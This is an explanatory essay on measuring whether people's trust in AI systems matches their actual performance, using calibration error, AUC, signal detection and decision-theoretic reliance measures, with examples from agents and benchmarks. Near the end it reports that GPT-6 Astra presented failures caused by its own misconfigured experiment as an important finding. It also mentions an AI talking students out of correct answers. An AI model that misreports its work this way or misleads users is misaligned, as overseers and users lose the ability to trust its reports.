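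## Comparing people's trust with the system's measured performance

In its pilot, NIST collected trust ratings and performance results for the same chatbots but published no comparison of the two. Researchers who make such comparisons study trust calibration, the match between a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness. A doctor over-trusts a lesion classifier if she trusts it more than its performance justifies, and under-trusts it if she trusts it less. Over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviours. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A doctor can over-rely without over-trusting, for example if she doubts incorrect advice but accepts it because she has no time to think about the case.

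### Why subtraction doesn't work

Suppose a user averages 5 on a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, and the system is 70% accurate. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which suggests slight over-trust. Rescaling the same score so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100% gives 67%, which suggests slight under-trust. The questionnaire doesn't measure how often the user expects the system to be right, so neither difference shows over-trust or under-trust.

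Accuracy alone also doesn't determine how much trust a system deserves. An accuracy of 70% is poor for a yes-or-no question but impressive for picking one diagnosis out of a thousand. It may be enough for recommending films but not for deciding whether to send patients home.

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as calibrated when it "matches the actual level of trustworthiness" in a given scenario. But the paper also defines a system as trustworthy when it satisfies the user's requirements. A system either satisfies them or doesn't, so this definition doesn't provide levels of trustworthiness for trust to match.

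They list three ways to assess calibration in practice. Researchers can compare people's ratings of a better and a worse system, check whether trust changes as the system changes, or measure how far people's behaviour departs from an ideal. Comparing ratings is the most common method because it is easy. Participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study trusted the good chatbot more than the bad one, as they should have, but they may still have trusted both too much. Tracking changes has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many points trust should rise when accuracy goes from 80% to 90%.

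### Asking people how often the system is right

Researchers can avoid the scale problem by asking people to estimate the system's accuracy. If a doctor expects a classifier to be right in 90 of 100 cases and it is right in 80, she overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Her estimate measures perceived trustworthiness. Another doctor could give the same estimate but trust the system less because he worries more about the errors.

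In the first experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with the model's explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer. The researchers then compared people's estimates and the model's confidence with the correct answers.

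They used two measures. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into $M$ groups by estimated probability and averages the gap between estimate and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,e_m - a_m\right|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers are in group $m$, $e_m$ is their average estimate and $a_m$ is the share that are right. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance and 40 answers a 60% chance. If 42 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right, the error is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.16$.

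A person can have no calibration error and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who says "80%" every time about a system that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers to reject. To measure discrimination, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. (Their printed formula gives no credit for ties, but analysts normally count a tie as half. This matters when people keep choosing round numbers.)

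| Model and questions | Share of answers right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at recognising right answers, although the models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were right. People also had much larger calibration errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated how likely the answers were to be right.

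Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, although low confidence was rare on the full multiple-choice benchmark. Someone who correctly guessed a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark would therefore have overestimated it on these questions. This can't explain the poor discrimination, because AUC depends only on how people rank the answers.

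### Uncertainty displays

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates after longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them recognise right answers. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence.

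The researchers then selected only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is promising evidence for wording that reflects the model's confidence, although it comes from filtering existing answers with thresholds tuned to the data rather than from a new experiment.

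People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve in the selected trials. This is not very surprising, because if a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options, the other three have an average chance of 20% each. A person who doesn't know the subject should therefore still choose the model's answer, even knowing that it is probably wrong. Participants kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

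Even a perfect display of a model's confidence would leave many errors hidden. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one confidence measure across 30 combinations of models and tasks. It also gives an illustration in which a model uses a well-calibrated signal to withhold doubtful answers. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, users would see at most about 37 right ones and two wrong ones, instead of 75 right and 25 wrong.

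The confidence display in Küper and colleagues' dermatology experiment was even less informative. The researchers had picked the system's errors at random, so the display gave doctors almost no help in deciding which advice to reject.

### Two users who rely equally often

Researchers can also compare reliance with the correctness of the advice, case by case. Suppose two users each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI system that is right on 80:

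| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Follows any advice | 86% | 86% |
| Final answers correct | 78 | 94 |

A user who rejects wrong advice on a yes-or-no question gets the right answer, so A has 78 correct answers (72 + 6) and B has 94 (80 + 14). The system alone gets 80 right, so B does much better than the system, while A would have scored two points more by following it every time. A study that recorded only how often they followed the system would find no difference between them.

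Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, separates a user's ability to tell right advice from wrong from her general tendency to follow advice. If $H$ is the share of right advice she follows and $F$ is the share of wrong advice she follows, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a tendency to follow. B's $H$ is 100%, which would make $d'$ infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this adjustment, $d'$ is 0.76 for A and 3.0 for B, while $c$ is −0.88 and −1.00. The two users are about equally inclined to follow the system, but B is far better at recognising its mistakes.

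These figures are precise only when they are based on many wrong answers. A follows 14 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 48% to 85%. Each dermatologist in Küper and colleagues' experiment saw only five errors, so one doctor's share could only be a multiple of 20%.

### What counts as over-reliance

Suppose A and B first answer all 100 questions alone and get 64 right. Their first answer matches the system's advice in 56 cases, and it is right in 50 of these and wrong in six. They disagree with the system in the other 44 cases, and the system is right in 30 of those.

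*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements into four outcomes. If A and B keep their answers in the other 56 cases, their results are:

| First answer | Advice | What the user does | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches (correct AI reliance) | 22 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer (incorrect self-reliance) | 8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches (over-reliance) | 8 | 0 |
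| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer (correct self-reliance) | 6 | 14 |

In the table, A switches to right advice in 22 of 30 cases (73%) and resists wrong advice in 6 of 14 (43%), while B does both every time. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment rarely switched to right advice. If their mistakes were independent of the system's, the system was right in roughly two thirds of the cases where they disagreed with it, so they missed many correct answers.

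The count of over-reliance depends on whether it includes every time a person accepts wrong advice or only the times they abandon a right answer for it. For A, the counts are 14 and 8. For B, they are 6 and 0, because in those 6 cases she had already made the same mistake as the system.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to judging reliance by how each case turned out. It measures a person's reliance level by the switch fraction, which is how often she adopts the system's answer when it differs from her own, and compares this with the level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A and B both have a level of 30/44, or 68%. A decision-maker who could always tell whether the system or the user was right would also choose the system in 30 of the 44 disagreements. By this definition neither user over-relies, and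 A's problem is that she follows the system in the wrong cases.

If nothing about the cases shows when the system is wrong, a rational person would follow it in every disagreement, since it is right in 30 of the 44. A's reliance level of 68% would then be too low, even though she accepted plenty of wrong advice. Guo and colleagues designed their framework to resolve this kind of contradiction. Researchers had found that some teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on it too little, yet these researchers blamed the loss on people accepting the AI's mistakes.

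### Separating two kinds of loss

The framework divides a person's lost points into two parts. Let $R$ be the best score she could get with the available information by choosing between her answer and the system's. Let $R_0$ be the better of the two scores she would get by always following the system or always following herself. Then $\Delta = R - R_0$ is the most that the combination can add. If $R_\gamma$ is the best possible score at her actual reliance level and $P$ is her actual score, then

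$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_\gamma}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_\gamma - P}{\Delta}.$$

In the example, with perfect information about who is right, $R$ is 94, $R_0$ is 80 and $\Delta$ is 14. A has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 16/14, or 1.14. She loses more than the whole possible gain, so she scores below the system alone. A user who always followed the system would score 80, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. A needs help recognising the system's mistakes, so telling her to trust it more or less would be the wrong remedy.

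Because the framework measures losses in points, it gives little weight to harmless errors, such as following the wrong adviser when both had nearly the same chance of being right.

$R$ is hard to estimate in real experiments. When every case is a unique text, treating the observed outcomes as predictable makes the rational decision-maker appear to know almost every outcome in advance, which inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used the resulting upper bound for their main results. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions still held.

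### Stated accuracy and explanations

In a 2019 experiment, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. People's trust, measured through behaviour such as switching to the model's predictions, was affected by both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. The effect of the stated accuracy also depended on what people then observed, so a high advertised figure may lose influence once users have seen how the product performs. Telling people the accuracy also does not guarantee that they will act on it, since the dermatologists knew the figure and still rarely switched.

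In an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The conditions with AI predictions had this order, from the lowest performance and acceptance of the AI's advice to the highest:

1. the prediction alone
2. the prediction with randomly highlighted words
3. the prediction with example reviews
4. the prediction with words highlighted according to the model
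5. the prediction with the model's accuracy

Random highlighting carries no information about the review, yet people who saw it accepted more of the AI's advice than people who saw the prediction alone. They also did better, because the AI was consistently better than people at this task, so almost anything that led them to follow it more helped. Someone who always followed the AI would have outperformed all five groups. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

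In the reanalysis, stating the accuracy also led to less discrimination loss than meaningful highlighting did, with a similar reliance loss. This is a little puzzling, since the stated accuracy was the same for every review. Perhaps people who knew the figure overruled the AI only when they felt especially sure.

Bansal and colleagues made the comparison fairer by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants. People answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the AI's help. The AI gave no explanation, explained the answer it was most confident in, explained its top two answers, or explained either one or two depending on the question. In all four conditions, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations made people more accurate when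 the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They suggest designing explanations to show when the AI is likely to fail instead of adjusting people's overall trust.

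A third reanalysis shows why researchers should measure estimates and decisions separately. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and to make a yes-or-no prediction. With AI advice, people's probability estimates were better than those they made alone, but their yes-or-no predictions were about as good as without it.

### When more trust leads to worse decisions

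Trusting a system more can make a user less accurate, even if the system is usually right. Suppose a doctor is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a classifier is right in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree on 260, with the doctor right in 180 and the classifier right in 80. If a friendlier interface leads her to adopt the classifier's answer in an extra 10% of disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, she gains eight correct answers and loses 18. Patients would then get ten more wrong diagnoses, even though a survey would show higher trust.

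Bansal and colleagues found the same harm on questions the AI got wrong, although gains on other questions offset it. Jones and colleagues found it in conversations where an AI talked students out of correct answers. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised people's confidence without improving their ability to tell the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones, which is a warning sign even without a measured loss.

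More trust can improve people's results. In the hotel review task, people did better when they accepted the system's answers more often, even when meaningless highlighting caused them to do so. Whether more acceptance helps depends on which is more often right when the person and the system disagree, and a developer can measure that before changing the interface.

### Approving an agent's actions

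The same measures work for agents that run commands or send emails, if researchers can later establish which actions were right. Accuracy is a poor summary here because most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, ten of which would delete important files. A developer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, while one who reads each command, blocks eight of the ten and also refuses 50 harmless ones is right only 94.8% of the time.

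Suppose repairing a deletion takes 500 minutes and a needless refusal wastes one. Approving everything then wastes 5,000 minutes, while the careful developer's mistakes waste 1,050. Even if she spends ten seconds reading each command, which adds 167 minutes, she loses far less time. A decision-theoretic measure reflects this difference because it counts lost time instead of correct decisions.

New users of Anthropic's coding agent who automatically approved all its actions in a session were not distinguishing good actions from bad ones, but approving everything could have been sensible if mistakes were easy to undo. Without records of which actions were harmful and how much damage they did, researchers can't tell from usage logs how many people over-relied on the agent.

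### Trust after errors and updates

Trust that is well calibrated at one moment may not stay that way, because both the user and the system change. Liebherr and colleagues summarise a review of trust in automated systems, which found that users responded more strongly to a fall in reliability than to a comparable rise. In some studies, users trusted an agent more after it recovered from a small, brief lapse than they had before the lapse, but this did not happen after a serious lapse.

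A user who loses trust quickly after an error and regains it slowly may be well calibrated. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be 99% or 80% accurate. One right answer raises the probability that it is 99% accurate only from 50% to 55%, because an 80% accurate system also gets most answers right. One wrong answer instead lowers that probability from 50% to about 5%, and it would then take about 14 right answers in a row to bring it back to 50%.

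Trust also depends on the type of error a system makes. One experiment in computer security found that false alarms reduced trust more than missed threats did. The difference could be larger in everyday use, since operators notice every false alarm but may never hear about a miss. Operators at a plant may lose trust in a weld inspection system that often stops the line for good welds, but keep trusting one that misses defects.

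Many experiments are too short to reveal such changes. Liebherr and colleagues say that most research concerns short interactions. Vereschak and colleagues advise researchers to let people use a system long enough to record several stages of trust, and to introduce it carefully because first impressions matter.

An update that improves a model can make a well-calibrated user's decisions worse. User B in the earlier example had learned to reject 14 of the system's 20 wrong answers. Suppose an update corrects 16 of the 20 errors, including 12 that she used to catch, but introduces eight new ones. The system's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. If B keeps her habits, she rejects 12 answers that are now right, follows the eight new errors, and still follows two old ones. Her score falls from 94 to 78. Telling her the new accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because she needs to know which kinds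 of cases have changed.

### Dynamic calibration

Liebherr and colleagues propose that a system first measure a user's trust and then adapt to it. If trust was low, the system would present the evidence of its trustworthiness more openly. As trust grew, it could give fewer explanations, and the user might give up some control. A system that couldn't adapt by itself could at least be labeled with the level of trust it requires, much as software is labeled for beginners or experts.

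The rule has a serious gap, because high trust may be over-trust. A user who accepts every answer would get fewer explanations just when she needed a warning. Elsewhere in the paper, Liebherr and colleagues suggest that systems should signal when people trust them too much or too little. To do that, the system would have to compare the user's trust or reliance with evidence of its performance on similar cases. For example, a lesion classifier could show extra warnings when a doctor has stopped disagreeing with it on a type of photograph where it often fails.

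A system that adapts its explanations to users' trust would also need a good measure of trust during use. Questionnaires interrupt the work, physiological signals have no clear link to trust, and a doctor who stops disagreeing with the classifier may just have had a run of easy cases. Liebherr and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't manage changes in trust well, and they report no test of their proposal. An experiment would have to show that adaptive explanations improve decisions, since a system could use its trust measurements only to make people trust it more.

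### Checking the performance score

Researchers who compare trust with performance also have to validate the performance score. Benchmark results often leave a system's performance on the user's actual task uncertain, and Steinmetz and colleagues built part of their maturity model around how well developers know that performance.

In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six models did on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But when staff graded the two models' work on the real tasks, Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

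Suppose a researcher at Epoch trusts Fable much more than Astra. Her trust looks poorly calibrated when compared with the index, where the two models seem equally capable, but sensible when compared with the graded tasks. Researchers who used only the index could conclude that she is biased when her trust is based on experience.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmarks can differ from real work. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Epoch's own tasks include graphic design and planning research, and graders check the output against a list of requirements for human work.

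Earlier versions of the two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both scored 65% on these tasks in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the tested models' output length limit set too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the tested models. A user who saw only the write-up might well have believed it.

A score of 65% means that the model's work met 65% of the requirements on average, not that the model completed 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that if a human employee had submitted the same work, every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. A manager who expected a 65% chance of usable work would have trusted the model far too much, even though her estimate matched the published score.

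Combining benchmarks into one score can also hide differences that matter to users. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who trusted Fable 5.1 more could therefore have been right, even though it scored lower overall.

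Model rankings also vary across real tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but reports that it is weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks represent the work of one research group, so its results are better evidence of performance in a similar office than in a law firm or a hospital.

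For trust calibration, the most useful performance score is one that users can also estimate. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, in which human evaluators judged an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. Researchers could ask clients how many of 100 such projects they expect an agent to complete acceptably, then compare their answers with the measured result. They would need to name the model and repeat both measurements after each release, because a client who correctly answered "three" when the benchmark came out would be about 13 projects too low if they gave the same answer for Fable 5.
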